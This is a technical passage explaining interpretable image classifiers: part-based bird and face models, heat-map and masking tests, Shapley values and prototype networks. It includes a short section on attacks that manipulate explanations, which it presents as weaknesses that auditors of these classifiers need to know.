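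PDiscoNet also handled random noise better. At a moderately high noise level, it classified 77.9% of the birds correctly, compared with 71.4% for Huang and Li's network. Random noise is a much weaker test than changes chosen to fool a network, so this result is only weak evidence of resistance to attack.

### PEEB: matching parts with written descriptions

The parts that PDiscoNet finds have no names. *PEEB* (Pham, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts with 12 named bird parts, which GPT-4 describes for each species, for example "conical, silver-gray" for the beak of a Painted Bunting. PEEB builds on OWL-ViT, a program that finds objects from their names. It finds the best match for each part in the picture and converts both the part and its description into lists of numbers. The part's score is the dot product of the two lists, calculated by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the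 products. The logit of a species is the sum of its 12 part scores.

In an example from Pham and colleagues, PEEB classified a photograph of an Eastern Bluebird, a species missing from its list of 200, as an Indigo Bunting, another blue bird. To add the missing species, they copied the bunting's 12 descriptions and edited two of them, changing the throat from "distinct black patch" to "rusty" and the wings from "blue with small white square" to "blue with black tips".

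| Part | Indigo Bunting | Eastern Bluebird |
|---|---|---|
| Crown | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Forehead | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Nape | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Eyes | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Beak | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Throat | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Breast | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Belly | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Back | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Wings | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Legs | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Tail | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Sum | 6.26 | 6.56 |

The edit adds 0.13 for the throat and 0.17 for the wings, and PEEB now predicts "Eastern Bluebird" without retraining. A lead of 0.30 makes the bluebird 1.35 times as probable as the bunting, which fits the reported probabilities of 4.45% and 3.31%. Both are low because the remaining probability is divided among 199 other species.

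The beak scores highest in both columns but doesn't affect the choice between them. A reader who saw only the bluebird's scores would probably name the beak and eyes as the main reasons for the answer, although the throat and wings determined it.

PEEB's accuracy depends on the descriptions. When Pham and colleagues swapped them at random between species, accuracy on CUB fell from 64.3% to 0.9%. In the same test, the accuracy of an earlier method that adds descriptions to the species' name fell only from 53.8% to 52.9%. That method relied almost entirely on the names, so its descriptions would have been misleading as explanations.

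The 64.3% comes from a version of PEEB trained on a large bird collection that excluded CUB's test pictures. CLIP, a general model that matches pictures with text, reached 52.0% when given the species' common names, but only 6.0% with their scientific names. After further training on CUB, PEEB reached 88.8%, compared with 90.1% for the best ordinary classifier in the comparison. A version that uses six dog parts classified 92.2% of pictures from 120 breeds correctly, while the best ordinary classifier reached 97.0%.

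A high score doesn't mean the description is true. Pham and colleagues checked 20 species and found that 45% of GPT-4's descriptions were inaccurate. In their dog example, PEEB classifies a dog as an Alaskan Malamute partly because the ears score 0.441 for "long, silky, and set low". Malamutes have upright ears, so either the example mixes up two breeds or PEEB has learned to associate the breed with a wrong description. PEEB also scores parts that are hidden from view, because it always picks 12 matches.

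### Context leakage

Unlike BagNets, all these networks take a part's feature from a grid computed from the whole picture, which exposes them to context leakage. The networks built on transformers split the picture into small patches and mix information between them in every layer. The feature at the beak may therefore include the colour of the wings or the water behind the bird, in which case some of the evidence listed under "beak" comes from elsewhere. Van der Klis and colleagues acknowledge this problem in PDiscoNet.

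A direct test is to change pixels outside the part and see whether the part's score changes. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) proposes three versions of this test for models that first predict named features, such as "red fruit", and then the class. The first makes adversarial changes outside the feature's region, the second makes changes there that resemble ordinary variation in the data, and the third masks pixels there. If the score depends only on the feature's region, it should stay the same in all three. If it changes, an attacker may be able to alter a bird's "beak" score without touching the beak.

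Changing the background is a test of this kind, although it usually measures the effect on the predicted class, not on the part scores. In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) trained networks on CUB and tested them on Waterbird200, which shows the same species against misleading backgrounds. The accuracy of PDiscoFormer, a transformer-based successor to PDiscoNet, fell from 88.8% on CUB to 76.8% on Waterbird200, although it's supposed to classify the bird from its parts.

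An even clearer comparison is between two networks that both used outlines of the bird from a separate program. One processed the whole picture and then discarded the features outside the outline, which Aniraj and colleagues call late masking. It fell from 90.7% to 74.8%. The other removed the background before processing, which they call early masking, and fell only from 91.4% to 88.8%. Late masking produces a neat outline around the bird, but the background has already affected the features inside it.

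Information also leaks between parts of the same bird. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026), Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict attributes such as "has a black bill" from a single part's features. They compared the right part with the wrong ones using average precision, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1. With late masking in DINOv3, a widely used transformer, the right parts of a face scored only 0.036 higher than the wrong ones. When the network processed each part separately, the difference was 0.266.

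On birds the two figures were 0.019 and 0.070. The second is still small, probably because the colour of a bird's head is related to the colour of its wings. A wing can therefore be a fair clue to the head even without leakage, so the comparison with separately processed parts is necessary.

### Processing each part alone

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured how much trained classifiers depend on leakage. They had each network process its parts one at a time, with all other patches removed, and combine the results by its usual rule. They then retrained the last layers under the same restriction. The table gives accuracies on CUB. The three "Proto" networks compare image regions with stored prototypes.

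| Network | Normal | Parts alone | Parts alone, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |

The drops don't measure leakage exactly, since a network trained on whole pictures may do badly on fragments just because they are unfamiliar. PDiscoFormer's recovery to 85.1% suggests that unfamiliarity caused much of its drop. The other three recovered far less. ProtoViT's regions cover only about 16% of the picture, which leaves little information for classification, but it still reached only 44.8% when Tomczyk and colleagues retrained it with larger parts.

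Their tests on pixels are easier to interpret. When they replaced a part with a flat colour, PDiscoFormer's scores for the missing parts kept 66% of their original size on average. When they kept the part and replaced the others, its scores changed by 43%. They also compared the contribution the network assigned to each part with the effect of removing that part. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings match and about 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.34 for PDiscoFormer and lower for the other three networks. They didn't test PEEB, but its transformer mixes information between patches in the same way.

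Another prototype network, built on a very large transformer, identified only 9% of species when it processed just the parts assigned to the bird, but 90% when it processed just the "background". The network itself decides what counts as background, and that region may include much of the bird, since twigs and sky are hardly enough to distinguish 200 species that well. Either way, a list of the bird's parts would poorly describe where the evidence was.

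### Masking the input, and what can still leak

The remedy is to remove the rest of the image before computing a part's features. iFAM, a 2025 design by Aniraj and colleagues, does this in two stages. The first processes the whole image and selects the patches that belong to the object, and the second classifies the object from those patches alone. On Waterbird200, iFAM reached 86.2%, almost ten percentage points more than PDiscoFormer.

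The design also makes it possible to remove a part from the list. In a test with cats and dogs, where most of the training dogs were outdoors, one of iFAM's eight parts covered indoor furnishings. Leaving it out raised the accuracy on the hardest group from 78.8% to 81.7% without retraining. But iFAM merges the remaining parts before the second stage, so information can still leak between them, for example from a bird's wings to its beak.

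The 2026 design by Aniraj and colleagues processes each part separately in the second stage. They tested it on chest X-rays by checking whether the part that most strongly indicated a disease overlapped the area radiologists had marked. It did 76% of the time, compared with 58% for the one-stage version. Part of the gain may come from the new design's tendency to produce larger parts, since any overlap counts. The figure was only 28% when patches outside a part kept a small weight instead of none, so the boundaries also have to be strict. Both two-stage designs need roughly twice the computation, because the picture goes through a transformer twice.

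Tomczyk and colleagues' own network, IsoPartFormer, scores each of up to six parts from that part's patches alone, and each pair of parts from the patches of those two. The logit is the exact sum of these scores. Isolating the parts lowers accuracy on CUB only slightly, from 92.6% for a version that lets all patches interact to 91.9%. The contributions assigned to parts predict the effect of removing a part much better, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

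The researchers also replaced one part of a bird with the same part from a similar species. In the version with full interaction, the new part's score still favoured the original species 86% of the time, because the rest of the bird influenced it. In the isolated version, the score favoured the original species 3% of the time and the new species 65% of the time.

In a pilot study with 33 people, participants correctly predicted a model's answer 52% of the time from IsoPartFormer's explanations and 33% of the time from PDiscoFormer's. The study is too small to settle how useful such explanations are, but it does test them on people.

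The guarantee applies only after the parts are outlined, and the program that outlines them uses the whole picture. The outlines could therefore carry information about the species, but this doesn't seem to happen. When every part was filled with a flat colour, the part scores identified 0.7% of the birds, compared with 0.5% for guessing.

Changes to the outlines are a bigger problem. When Tomczyk and colleagues put birds on backgrounds from other pictures and kept the original outlines, no part score changed. When they let the program outline the parts again, IsoPartFormer changed its answer for 21.5% of the pictures, slightly more than the version with full interaction. An attacker who can't change the beak's score directly could therefore try to change which pixels count as the beak.

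## FaceX and masking tests: region importance measured in a finished classifier

IsoPartFormer's part scores are exact because its designers built the whole network around them. Most face classifiers in use process the whole picture at once and don't compute part scores. There are two common ways to get part scores from such a classifier once it is finished. One is to compute a heat map, which gives each pixel a value for its importance to the predicted class, and add up or average the values in each region. The other is the masking test, which hides a region and measures how far the class probability falls. Both are meant to give contribution scores, but they can give conflicting results for the same face.

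### From heat map to region score

*FaceX* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) uses heat maps to look for bias in classifiers that predict attributes such as gender or age. The tool first needs an outline of each region, drawn by human annotators or a separate program. The 19 regions are the skin, both eyebrows, both eyes, both ears, the nose, the inside of the mouth, the upper lip, the lower lip, the neck, the hair, the clothes, the background, and four accessories (eyeglasses, earrings, necklace and hat).

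The heat map comes from Grad-CAM, a popular variant of the class activation map. Grad-CAM takes the network's last grid of features and gives each feature one weight, which is the average over the grid of how much the class's logit would rise if the feature rose slightly. It then adds up the weighted features at each location:

heat(i) = w(1) × A(1,i) + w(2) × A(2,i) + …, or 0 if the sum is negative

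Here A(k,i) is the value of feature k at location i, and w(k) is its weight. FaceX enlarges the map to the size of the picture, scales it to run from 0 to 1, and averages it over each region:

region score = sum of the heat inside the region / number of pixels in the region

A score of 0.8 for the lips means that their average heatmap value is 80% of the highest value in the picture. Like the values in a displayed class activation map, this score can't be converted into logits.

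Finally, FaceX averages each region's score over all the test pictures that show the region. This gives 19 scores for the classifier, which FaceX displays as colours on a drawing of a face. It also cuts the test pictures into small squares and displays the 20 hottest for each region, to show which details in the region are hot.

### The lipstick classifier

To test FaceX, Sarridis and colleagues trained classifiers on skewed selections from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In one selection, 99% of the women wore lipstick and 99% of the men didn't. A network can then classify nearly every training picture correctly by detecting lipstick, which is easier to learn than gender. When they applied FaceX to test pictures in which lipstick and gender were unrelated, the lips ranked first among the 19 regions, and the hottest squares showed lips with lipstick. Heat maps of six individual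 faces were much less clear, and only some highlighted the mouth.

The researchers repeated this with other attributes and with age instead of gender. The table gives the position of the region where the misleading attribute appears.

| Misleading attribute | Gender classifier | Age classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 1 | 1 |
| Smile | 1 | 1 |
| Necklace | 2 | 1 |
| Blond hair | 3 | 2 |
| Earrings | 5 | 1 |
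| Eyeglasses | 6 | 3 |

The average position is 2.25, compared with about 10 for a random order. In the gender classifier trained on eyeglasses, the eyes, eyebrows and nose ranked highest, so the heatmap highlighted the right area, but mostly under labels other than eyeglasses. Sarridis and colleagues caution that the test assumes the networks learned the shortcut, which nobody can check directly.

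The lips' first place is also weaker evidence than it looks, because lips also ranked first in a gender classifier trained on CelebA without deliberate skew. Lipstick and gender are already strongly related in CelebA. A more informative comparison is with a classifier trained on FairFace, a dataset balanced by gender and race. The table covers the regions of the five attributes most closely related to gender in CelebA.

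| Region | Trained on CelebA | Trained on FairFace |
|---|---|---|
| Lips | 1 | 13 |
| Necklace | 3 | 6 |
| Earrings | 6 | 4 |
| Skin | 7 | 7 |
| Hair | 18 | 16 |

Four of the five regions are among the top seven for CelebA, which Sarridis and colleagues count as a success. But three of the five are also among the top seven for FairFace, so the main evidence is the lips, which rank first for CelebA and thirteenth for FairFace.

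Earrings and necklaces rank high in the FairFace classifier, which could reveal another bias, as Sarridis and colleagues suggest, or could come from the coarseness of the heat map. They recommend enlarging pictures to about 512 by 512 pixels before computing the map. In a ResNet this gives a grid of 16 by 16 values, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. An earring is often smaller than that, so its score may belong to the ear or the cheek. A larger network doesn't necessarily produce a more accurate map, according to *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), which compares heat maps with areas that experts marked on X-rays.

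Transformers have no such grid of convolutional features. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) reviews the ways Grad-CAM has been adapted to them and finds that what the maps measure varies. Some adaptations multiply gradients by the network's attention values instead of computing one weight per feature, and many papers don't specify which internal values they used. Two region scores labelled "Grad-CAM" may therefore not be comparable.

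### Large regions and hot regions

FaceX divides by the size of the region because totals favour large regions. The numbers below are made up.

| Region | Pixels | Average heat | Total heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 20,000 | 0.2 | 4,000 |
| Nose | 2,000 | 0.6 | 1,200 |
| Eyes | 800 | 0.9 | 720 |

The skin is the most important region by total heat and the eyes are the least important, but ranking by average heat reverses the order. Both rankings are correct, though a reader who sees only the totals (skin 4,000, nose 1,200, eyes 720) would probably draw the wrong conclusion about the eyes.

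The same effect appears in real data. In *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*, Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi (2025) studied nine face recognition networks. Each network turns a photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers computed how much each pixel contributed to the similarity between two photographs of the same person, for 1,000 people with 10 to 20 photographs each. They then counted the contributing pixels in each of 19 regions.

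General facial skin accounted for 51 to 60% of these pixels, depending on the network, and the nose for only 8 to 12%. Borsukiewicz and colleagues attribute the skin's high share to its large area. When they counted only the strongest 1% of pixels, the nose's share rose to between 19 and 30%. The two eyes together still accounted for less than 5%, though they are much smaller than the nose.

The heat maps differed from person to person. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), maps from two photographs of the same person overlapped by 0.20 to 0.57, and maps of different people by 0.04 to 0.13. Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that the networks use a pattern specific to each person. But some of the difference may come from how they aligned the photographs. They aligned each person's photographs with a reference photograph of that person, so two people's noses could be in different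 places, reducing the overlap even if both maps highlighted the nose.

Scores also vary widely between photographs of the same person. For one person in the study, the nose's share of the strongest pixels averaged 18% but ranged from 4% to 44%. Another person's eyes had a share of only 0.2%, while the eyeglasses had 15%, probably because the program that outlines the regions labeled the area around the eyes as glasses. Part scores could therefore make the eyes look unimportant just because of how the pixels were labeled.

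### Heat outside the expected region

For some tasks, we know where the evidence should be. In *Verifying Deep Learning-based Decisions for Facial Expression Recognition*, Rieger, Kollmann and colleagues (2020) trained a network to recognise eight facial movements related to pain, such as lowered brows or a wrinkled nose. The network outperformed OpenFace, an established program, on all seven movements that both could recognise. They then checked whether the network's heat maps highlighted the part of the face that moves.

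They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output score and passes it back through the network. Each unit divides its share of the score, called its relevance, among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each supplied. If one input supplied 3 and another 1, they get three quarters and one quarter of the unit's relevance. At the end, every pixel has a share. Rieger and colleagues drew a box around the relevant part of the face and calculated how much of the positive relevance fell inside it. The table gives averages for four movements in three collections of pictures, counting only pictures the network classified correctly.

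| Movement | Actor Study | CK+ | UNBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered brows | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| Wrinkled nose | 36% | 74% | 69% |
| Raised upper lip | 20% | 52% | 44% |
| Dropped jaw | 49% | 33% | 20% |

Only 6 of the 23 averages for all the movements exceeded 50%. In some pictures, the network correctly detected lowered brows, but much of the relevance lay on the white background at the bottom. A few averages are based on very little data, such as the 44% for the raised upper lip, which comes from seven pictures.

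Rieger and colleagues conclude that the network's decisions aren't reasonable. They suspect biased training data or overfitting, where a network learns quirks of its training pictures. The heat on the background supports this. Heat elsewhere on the face is harder to interpret because facial movements often occur together. A network may detect lowered brows partly from narrowed eyes, for example. The percentages depend on the size of the box. If a box covers 10% of the picture and holds 50% of the relevance, the relevance inside it is nine times as dense as outside.

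This test compares the heat map with human knowledge of faces, so it doesn't measure whether the map is faithful to the network. A faithful map of a bad network would fail, and an unfaithful map that always highlighted the brows would pass. To find out whether the background mattered, one would have to change it and run the network again.

### Hiding a region

Wei, Chang and colleagues describe a masking test in *Explain Black-box Image Classifications Using Superpixel-based Interpretation*. They divide a picture into about 200 patches of similar colour and replace one patch at a time with a single flat colour. Because any one colour might influence the result, they try ten for each patch and average the classifier's probabilities. They choose the colours at random, in proportion to how common each is in the picture. When they chose from all possible colours, the method highlighted most of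 the sky around a vulture, so a region's measured importance depends partly on what replaces it.

Unlike Grad-CAM scores, masking scores can be negative. In a picture of a macaw, the long tail counted in favour of "macaw" and the body counted against it, perhaps because many other birds have similar bodies. The test also works without access to the inside of the network. It requires about 2,000 runs per picture, which took three minutes on the researchers' hardware.

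Wei and colleagues usually report the change in the base-2 logarithm of the odds, because the same fall in probability represents more evidence when the probability is close to one. On this scale, a fall from 0.60 to 0.56 counts as 0.24, and a fall from 0.99 to 0.95 counts as 2.38.

Masking can also be used to check a heat map. Borsukiewicz and colleagues blacked out the 1% of pixels that their maps ranked highest, and the similarity between photographs of the same person fell by an average of 0.115, from a little under 0.5. Blacking out the same number of random pixels lowered it by only 0.029. The maps evidently contain information about what the networks use. But random pixels often fall on hair or background, so choosing them from the middle of the face would have made the test stricter.

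Masking whole features gives a different ranking from the heat maps. In *Face inpainting with Identity Preserving Latent Diffusion Models* (2026), hiding the eyes reduced a face's similarity to its original the most, followed by the nose and then the mouth. In the heat maps, the nose scored far higher than the eyes. The two studies measured different things with different networks, and the eye masks included a margin that the other masks lacked, so the disagreement doesn't mean that either ranking is wrong.

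### Two eyes when one is enough

Masking one region at a time can miss evidence that another region duplicates. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 if at least one eye is visible and 0.30 if neither is. Masking either eye alone changes nothing, but masking both lowers the probability by 0.65. Each eye would therefore score 0 on its own, although the eyes are the main reason for the answer. Gradients can have the same problem, because slightly changing one eye may hardly affect the output if the other is enough.

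The Shapley value solves this by starting with no parts, adding them one at a time in every possible order, and averaging what each part adds. With two eyes, whichever comes first raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.95, a gain of 0.65, and the other then adds nothing. Each eye comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each gets (0.65 + 0)/2 = 0.325, and the two values sum to the full 0.65.

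This division is fair but hides how the eyes work together. The table compares the classifier with two others.

| | No eyes visible | One eye | Both eyes | Fall when one eye is masked | Shapley value of each eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One eye is enough | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Each eye adds the same | 0.30 | 0.625 | 0.95 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Both eyes are necessary | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.325 |

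All three classifiers give each eye a Shapley value of 0.325, but they would respond very differently to a cat with one eye closed. Oh found a similar pattern in tabular data, where features with nearly the same SHAP score often behaved differently. Masking each eye separately and then both together, and reporting all three results, shows these differences.

That is easy with two eyes but not with all 19 of FaceX's regions, which can be present or absent in 524,288 combinations. Programs usually estimate Shapley values from a sample of these combinations. Wei and colleagues let the user choose a few patches to mask together. Masking two to four patches took between 30 seconds and three minutes because the number of colour combinations grows quickly with each added patch.

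Redundancy also affects what a network learns. Sarridis and colleagues trained 12 classifiers on pictures in which two attributes, such as blond hair and a smile, were both correlated with gender or age. The higher-ranked of the two corresponding regions had an average FaceX rank of 1.25, and the other averaged 6.67. They suggest that a network learns the easier clue and gains little from learning the other. If so, a low score for hair doesn't rule out a hair bias in the training data.

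### A masked face is an unfamiliar input

A second weakness of masking is that the network may not have been trained on faces with a grey rectangle over the eyes. Its probability for a class could fall because the eyes are hidden or because the rectangle is unlike anything in the training set. The rectangle could also resemble evidence for a class. If most people in sunglasses in the training set were men, a black band over the eyes could raise a gender classifier's probability for "man".

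Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 0.95 probability of showing a woman. The probability falls to 0.70 when a black band covers the eyes, to 0.88 when a skin-coloured patch covers them, and to 0.94 when another program replaces them with realistic generated eyes. The eyes' measured contribution is therefore 0.25, 0.07 or 0.01, depending on the replacement. The program may have inferred from the rest of the face that it should generate a woman's eyes. If so, the picture still contains the evidence from the eyes, and the test underestimates their importance.

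The replacement can also affect some groups more than others. In the study by Borsukiewicz and colleagues, black pixels reduced similarity scores most for East Asian and white people. The researchers think this is partly because black stands out more against lighter skin. A difference in masking scores between groups could therefore come partly from the colour of the mask rather than entirely from how the network recognises people.

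Training a new classifier on pictures without the region would avoid unfamiliar inputs, but Wei and colleagues reject this as impractical. The new network would also learn to make better use of the remaining parts, so it wouldn't show how much the original relied on the missing region. Hiding random parts while training the original network, as van der Klis and colleagues did with PDiscoNet, is a better option, but it can't be done once the classifier is finished.

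### What people understand from the explanation

Even an accurate heat map is of little use if people can't read it. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of explaining a network that recognises six facial expressions. It tests heat maps with and without the photograph showing through, simple outlines of the face, and two kinds of computer-drawn sketch. The paper's own kind, also called SketchXplain, concentrates its lines on the features that matter to the prediction, such as raised eyebrows or a dropped jaw.

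In initial interviews with 19 people, most found a heat map without the photograph unhelpful because they couldn't tell what the coloured areas meant. The version with the photograph was easier to use, but one participant took it as confirmation of their own answer: "I should be correct since I see the curvy mouth highlighted." The highlight showed only where the network's evidence was, and an angry mouth could have been highlighted just as strongly.

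In a larger test, 176 people each saw 72 images for between 33 and 500 milliseconds per image. After each one, they chose the expression and up to three facial movements they had noticed. Heat maps without the photograph did worst on both questions, and longer viewing didn't help people identify the expression from them. Among the explanations without a photograph, SketchXplain conveyed facial movements best, except at the shortest duration. At 33 milliseconds, people identified the expression better from SketchXplain or a simple outline than from the photograph itself. They also remembered movements of the mouth and nose better than those of the eyes and eyebrows, so readers in a hurry may notice only the mouth and nose movements in an explanation that lists both.

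The test measured how well an image communicates an expression, not how well people understood the network. Zhang and colleagues make this distinction and note that they didn't test whether people could spot the network's mistakes. That matters because SketchXplain adjusts its lines to match the predicted label as well as the photograph, so if the network misclassifies a sad face as angry, the sketch may look angrier than the face does. Zhang and colleagues describe the sketches as rationalisations, which add steps outside the original network to produce a plausible explanation.

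### Changing the heat map but not the class

Someone may be able to mislead an auditor by changing a classifier's explanation without changing its answer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that earlier researchers made tiny changes to pictures that drastically changed the heat map but left the prediction almost the same. This works on several gradient-based methods, including Grad-CAM.

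A heat map based on gradients can change abruptly while the prediction barely moves, because many networks compute a function made of flat pieces joined at edges. Suppose the output rises with a slope of 1 up to a certain point and a slope of 5 after it. Moving from 0.01 before the point to 0.01 after it raises the output by only 0.06, but the slope, which the heat map shows, jumps from 1 to 5.

Those attacks needed access to the network's weights. The attack in *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) needs only the network's predictions and explanations. If a network classifies a picture as a dog, with cat as the second most likely class, the attack takes another picture that the network very confidently classifies as a cat. It finds the pixel values that matter most for "cat" and blends them faintly into the same positions in the dog picture. The table gives results for one type of heat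 map when the attack used the top 10% of these values and moved the dog picture's values 3% of the way towards them. Two maps with the same total heat and no overlap would differ by 200%.

| Network | Change in heat map, attack | Change in heat map, random noise | Change in confidence, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 48.9% | 40.1% | 1.1 points |
| ViT-B16 (a transformer) | 49.8% | 23.6% | 0.8 points |

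On ResNet-18, random noise changed the heat maps four fifths as much as the attack did, so the maps are unstable even without an attacker. The transformer's maps changed less under noise but just as much under attack. These figures count changes at every pixel, including heat that moves from one corner of an eye to the other. Region scores would average out some of these changes, so they may be more stable than the maps. Pesce and colleagues didn't try to move heat from one part of the face to another, and an attack that did might change region scores more.

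Adversarial training is only a partial remedy. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarial training makes heat maps sharper and more stable under random noise, but can make them less stable relative to changes in the network's output. Smoothing the network's internal feature maps restored much of the lost stability. Neither result shows that the heat maps would withstand an adaptive attack.

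An attacker who controls training can make the network itself produce misleading class activation maps. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) describes networks trained to push the heat in these maps to the edges of the picture. It attributes the weakness partly to standard maps explaining only one class's logit, and proposes a map based on the whole decision.

Masking is also vulnerable to this kind of tampering. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work in which a model discriminated on ordinary data but appeared fair under SHAP and LIME, which, like masking, alter the input and observe the output. One way to build such a model is to have it detect masked pictures, which look unusual. A gender classifier could rely on lipstick in ordinary photographs but switch to a harmless rule whenever it detected a blank patch. Masking the lips would then not reveal its reliance on lipstick, so an auditor would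 also need ordinary-looking test pictures, such as photographs of the same people with and without lipstick.

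## Prototype networks: birds classified by comparison with parts of cars

A heat map shows only where a classifier found its evidence. A prototype network also shows what it compared each region with. Its prototypes are stored features of small patches from its training pictures, and it classifies a new picture by how closely the picture's regions match them. For a photograph of a woodpecker, it might display the bird's head beside a woodpecker's head from the training set, with a similarity score of 6.5. The score measures how similar the two patches are after the network has turned them into lists of numbers, though most readers will conclude from it that the heads look alike.

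### How ProtoPNet scores a bird

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet. It starts with an ordinary image network, which turns the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 locations and describes each location by a feature of 128 to 512 numbers. ProtoPNet stores ten prototypes for each of the 200 bird species in CUB, or 2,000 in all, and each prototype is a list of the same length as a feature. The network computes the squared distance d² between a prototype and the feature at every location, and converts it into a similarity:

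similarity = ln[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

The small constant ε keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero. If ε is 0.0001, squared distances of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0 give similarities of 0.69, 2.40, 4.61 and 9.21. Only the best of the 49 locations counts, and the logit of species c is a weighted sum over all the prototypes:

logit(c) = w(1,c) × g(1) + w(2,c) × g(2) + … + w(2000,c) × g(2000)

Here g(j) is the highest similarity that prototype j reaches anywhere in the picture, and w(j,c) is the prototype's weight for species c. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 for its head and 4.392 for its wing.

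The similarity g(j) is a presence score for something resembling the prototype, and its product with the weight is a contribution score. As in a BagNet, the contributions add up exactly to the logit but don't predict the result of a masking test. Masking the woodpecker's head removes only part of the head prototype's contribution, because the similarity score then comes from the next-best match elsewhere in the picture.

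Training uses only species labels, without marking where the head or any other part is. It first adjusts the features and prototypes together, so that every picture has a location close to some prototype of its own species, while all its locations stay away from the prototypes of other species. At this stage a prototype is a list of numbers that may not match any real patch. Next, a step called projection replaces each prototype with the nearest feature from a training picture of the same species, which is why ProtoPNet can display the prototype as a piece of a photograph. Finally, training readjusts the weights. They start at 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others, and a penalty pushes the negative ones towards zero, so that each species' score depends mainly on its own prototypes.

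Projection could change the network's answers, but Chen and colleagues prove that a correct answer stays the same if the prototypes move only slightly and the right species has a large enough lead. With ten prototypes per species, the proof requires that species' logit to be at least 13.9 higher than any other, so it doesn't cover closer decisions. In their tests, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes.

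### PIP-Net and ProtoViT

ProtoPNet's training pulls patches from the same class together, whether or not they look alike. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues illustrate the problem in *PIP-Net* with drawings of children who are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog. A network can classify these drawings correctly with a single prototype that matches both suns and dogs. PIP-Net therefore first learns its prototypes without class labels. It receives two altered copies of the same picture, and training rewards it for assigning a patch to the same prototype in both.

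At each location, PIP-Net applies a softmax over the prototypes, so that ideally one prototype gets a share close to 1. A prototype's highest share in the picture is its presence score, between 0 and 1. The class score is again a weighted sum, but no weight can be negative, and PIP-Net doesn't apply a softmax over the classes when it classifies a new picture. If a picture contains no familiar parts, all the classes should score close to zero and the network can give no answer, which DeepGestalt can't do for a healthy face. PIP-Net illustrates each prototype with the ten patches that match it best, and has no projection step.

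Nauta and colleagues checked whether a prototype stands for one part of a bird by counting how often its ten best matches contained the same annotated part. The figure was 93% for the best PIP-Net and 46% for ProtoPNet. Some of the gain comes from a newer base network, since a PIP-Net built on ResNet-50 reached 65%. PIP-Net also gives much shorter explanations, with about four prototypes for the predicted species.

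*Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) keeps ProtoPNet's projection step but replaces the base network with a transformer. In this model, ProtoViT, a prototype has up to four pieces, which match different patches near one another. The prototype can therefore follow the shape of a wing or a leg, whereas ProtoPNet uses a rectangle. The similarity is the sum of the pieces' cosine similarities, rescaled if training has dropped some pieces, and ranges from −4 to 4. The best ProtoViT classified 85.8% of CUB's test pictures correctly, compared with 84.0% for the same transformer without prototypes.

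### Replacing the prototypes

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested whether ProtoViT's prototypes have to come from pictures of the right birds, or of birds at all. They trained ProtoViTs on CUB, then ran a different collection of pictures through the trained networks and replaced each prototype with the features of the most similar patches. Finally, they readjusted the weights of the last layer.

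One collection contained 2,044 photographs of 13 kinds of bird that the researchers hadn't found in CUB, such as bald eagles and king penguins. The other contained 8,144 photographs of cars. The table gives the networks' accuracy on CUB's birds.

| Transformer | Original prototypes | Unfamiliar birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
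| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| Average | 85.9% | 83.2% | 82.4% |

On average, accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points with the unfamiliar birds and by 3.6 with the cars. The best network still identified 85.7% of the birds by comparing them with parts of cars, almost exactly the accuracy Ma and colleagues had reported with bird prototypes.

The search for close matches made a large difference. Baniecki and Biecek tried a simpler method without it, using the new pictures in the projection step of ordinary training and assigning them to bird species at random. Accuracy fell by 12.5 points with pictures of cars. They report a loss of 3.5 points with unfamiliar birds, but their results for the three networks show an average loss of 4.6.

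The replacement works because ProtoViT compares lists of numbers rather than pictures. Thousands of car photographs include some patches whose lists are close to that of a bird's wing or eye, so replacing the bird patch with the car patch changes the similarities little. The patches may share a colour, a texture or something nobody could name. In one example, the altered network matched the eye of a Least Auklet, a small seabird, with a headlight and scored the match 3.23 out of 4. It also matched the blue plumage of a Lazuli Bunting with blue parts of a car. Baniecki and Biecek warn that even these interpretations are guesses about what the network learned.

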